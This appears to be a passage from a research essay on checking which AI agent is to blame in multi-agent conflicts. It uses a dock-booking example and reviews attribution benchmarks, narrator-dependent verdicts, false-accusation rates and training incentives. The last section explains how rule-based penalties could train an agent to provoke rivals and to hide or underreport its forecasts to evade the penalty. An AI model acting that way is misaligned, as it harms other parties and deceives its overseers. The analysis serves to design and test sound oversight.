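| Opus-5 with a graph (2026) | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, a rival graph method, with DeepSeek-V3.2 (2026) | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |

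Even the best of these methods identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, and on long logs it usually identifies the wrong step. The layout of the log also affects accuracy. When Bakish and colleagues merely grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, the share of decisive steps that the older model Sonnet-4 found in the short logs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. The researchers argue that scoring models against a single label makes them look worse than they are, and that several runs of different models together cover the experts' views fairly well.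 The combined results help an engineer who wants a list of things to fix, but they are less useful to a checker that has to suspend one agent.

### Scores that a simple rule can match

Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. The benchmark's designers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which agent and step were responsible. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already find nearly all the errors in them.

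*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that high scores on such a benchmark can mean very little. In one part, a simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation found every inserted error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. The agent's written reasoning also happened to stop right after the error. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training lost at most 9 points.

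A scoring rule that gives partial credit can also hide bad judgement. On a benchmark where several agents may be at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% under such a rule, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only a fully correct list of the agents at fault counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a simple rule that always blames the last step. The rule is right 67% to 96% of the time on the paper's data, mostly because the agents gave up, and by convention the labels for those runs point to the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. A checker for the dock should also have to beat rules such as "blame whoever acted last" and "blame whoever broke a rule first",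 because otherwise its owner could save money by using one of those rules instead.

All these tests cover failures of cooperation, where the agents wanted the same result. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive step assumes that once someone corrects the mistake, every later step will be correct. That is a fair assumption for agents that share a goal, but not for rivals. If A had booked only half the slots, B might still have cancelled some of them.

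Labeling the earliest decisive mistake also ignores escalation, as does any rule based only on the first breach. A model trained on such labels might learn to excuse everything after the first wrong.

### When the same quarrel gets a different verdict

There seems to be no comparable set of labelled conflicts between AI agents. The nearest tests use quarrels between people, mostly from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where someone describes a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. These tests can show whether a model's verdict depends on how someone tells the story, but they can't establish who was really to blame.

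van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 of these posts and rewrote them without changing the underlying conflict. They gave the results to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5. Small edits, such as a different weather report, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is mostly noise, because the models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when they saw the same post again. But verdicts changed 24.3% of the time when the researchers altered the point of view, either by telling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person and removing the forum's usual phrasing.

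The way the researchers asked for the verdict mattered even more. They tried asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a separate system message, and giving the model the story with no instructions. Only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three arrangements. When narrators added that they had done nothing wrong, the model often blamed them more.

These models are now old, but the verdicts of newer ones also depend on who is telling the story. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 pairs of stories from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for excessive agreement with users. Each pair describes one conflict, first from the side that Reddit readers had cleared and then from the other side. DeepSeek cleared both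 narrators in 43% of pairs through its public website and in 82.3% through its programming interface for developers. A firm that tested a blame checker through the website could therefore get quite different verdicts after connecting the model to its own software.

A model can clear both narrators without flattering them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which counts how often models clear both narrators across 1,591 pairs, warns that models early in training give the same label to nearly every post. A model that always answers "not at fault" would clear both narrators every time. It would also look perfectly stable in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, so a stability test needs some cases in which the verdict should change.

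There is less evidence about the parties' identities. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports a gender bias in models' verdicts that it says goes beyond general leniency. The experiments also had models answer as a man or a woman from one of 19 cultures. Names can suggest things other than gender, and at the dock they might instead suggest a large firm and a small one.

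None of these experiments changes the order of events. A fair test has to separate the order of events from the order in which someone reports them. If B had cancelled before A booked anything, the verdict should change, because B would have acted without provocation. The verdict should stay the same if the log lists step 4 first but gives the correct times.

### A test on the dock log

The dock's owner could test a checker by giving it altered versions of the same log.

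| Change to the log | What a sound checker should do |
|---|---|
| None, repeated 20 times | Give the same verdict |
| Swap the names A and B throughout | Blame the same conduct under the new name |
| Have A's firm tell the story, then B's firm, with the same facts | Give the same verdict |
| List the steps in reverse, with their times | Give the same verdict |
| Call one agent's firm large and the other's small | Give the same verdict |
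| Add a sentence about the weather | Give the same verdict |
| Put B's cancellation before A's full booking | Stop treating A's booking as a provocation |
| Add a rule against taking every free slot | Name A as the first to break a rule |
| Remove A's cancellations | Clear A of retaliation |

The repeated runs show how much the verdict varies by chance. If the checker's verdict changes 8% of the time when the same case is rerun and 9% of the time after the names are swapped, the names probably matter little. If it changes 25% of the time after the swap, the checker is biased or easily confused. The owner should count changes in the verdict on each step as well as in the final answer, because a checker can keep blaming B while its verdict on whether A's reply was justified changes.

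Testing the checker on one log is not enough, because a developer could tune it to pass. The owner could generate several hundred quarrels with different rules, costs and numbers of steps. In some of them, the first agent to act, the last to act and the one that caused the most damage should all be innocent of starting the conflict, so that a checker relying on any of those clues would fail. The owner can also use these quarrels to measure accuracy, since the correct answer is known wherever the written rules settle who started the conflict.

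### When half the accusations are false

Suppose an agent takes part in 1,000 conflicts and starts 100 of them. A checker accuses it in 90% of the conflicts it started and in 10% of the others. The checker makes 90 correct accusations and 90 false ones, so half of its accusations are false, even though it is right about 90% of all the conflicts.

The proportion depends heavily on how often the agent really starts conflicts.

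| Conflicts the agent started, out of 1,000 | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

A checker that did well on a test set where the agent started half of the conflicts could do badly at a dock where the agent rarely starts them. For nine out of ten accusations to be correct when the agent started 100 conflicts, the checker would have to cut its wrongful accusation rate from 10% to about 1%.

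The owner could require two checkers to agree. If their mistakes were independent, they would make 81 correct accusations and 9 false ones, but miss 19 instead of 10 of the conflicts that the agent started. But two language models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, and a second checker adds little if both favour the narrator.

How many false accusations are acceptable depends on what an accusation leads to. If an accusation has a 50% chance of being right, suspending the agent makes sense only when leaving a guilty agent active would do more harm than suspending an innocent one. A less drastic response is to have a person read the log. Naagarajan and Streif recommend this for their own detector, which they would use to rank runs for review. At the dock, a reviewer would read 180 logs instead of 1,000 and still see 90 of the 100 that involve a guilty agent.

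Totals are also more reliable than single verdicts. In 1,000 conflicts, an agent that never starts one would receive about 100 false accusations, and rarely more than 130 by chance. The agent in the example would receive about 180 accusations. Similarly, in a set of logs from one team, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. But totals do not remove bias. If the checker is harsher on small firms, their agents will build up bad records however many conflicts it examines.

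### Teaching an agent to provoke

An accurate checker can still encourage bad conduct if it enforces the wrong rule. Suppose A's developers penalise it during training whenever it is the first to break a rule against harming others. If A gains when the other side strikes first, acts that make such a strike more likely will score well, as long as they break no rule themselves. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it will strengthen these acts whether or not A understands or intends their effect.

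Suppose a slot is worth 10 to either firm, and the rule lets A respond to any cancellation by taking four of B's slots. If B cancels two of A's slots, A loses 20 and then gains 40, for a net gain of 20. A full booking has a 60% chance of leading to this, which adds an expected 12 to the value of the slots themselves. A half booking has a 10% chance, which adds 2. If B does not retaliate again, the rule therefore gives A an extra expected gain of 10 for provoking B with a full booking, and the penalty never applies because B always cancels first.

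Limiting the reply to the two slots that A lost would remove this gain. A would profit again if the checker suspended B and let A's firm take over B's other bookings. The owner could prevent this by giving a suspended agent's slots to a third firm or leaving them empty. But a rule that only compensates the victim does not stop an agent that benefits in some other way, such as when a rival with a bad record loses customers.

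Penalising foreseeable provocation as well could discourage it, but could also teach an agent to give in to anyone who threatens it. In the example, a penalty of more than 10 for the full booking would make it unprofitable as a way to provoke B, but the penalty would also apply when A's firm needed all six slots for deliveries.

B's developers could exploit that by making B quick to cancel, so that A leaves more slots free. As before, measuring provocation by how an ordinary booking agent would react would remove most of this advantage. It would also help to keep the penalty from depending on A's own forecast. A could avoid such a penalty by making no forecasts or reporting low ones, so the 60% estimate in A's log is useful evidence only while A has no reason to hide it.

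False accusations are a bigger worry here than with first strikes, because most lawful acts that annoy somebody are justified. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 full bookings are needless provocations, and the checker again catches 90% of these and wrongly accuses in 10% of the rest. It would make 18 correct accusations and 98 false ones, so A's firm would learn mainly that booking slots is risky.

A narrower penalty is easier to defend. It would apply only if A had a milder option that served its legitimate purpose nearly as well, and an ordinary agent would have been much less likely to react badly to that option. Taking three unneeded slots would meet both conditions, while booking six slots for six deliveries would meet neither. The penalty would miss some clever provocations, especially when A can invent a purpose. A written duty, such as leaving two slots free until the day before, is better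 still if the parties can agree on one, because A can obey it without predicting how anyone will react.

These are predictions about training, so developers should test them. They could pair A with the same agents before and after training and count who strikes first. If A strikes first less often but its partners do so more often, A has probably learned to provoke them. The partners must not learn anything between the two rounds, because their own learning could also explain the change.
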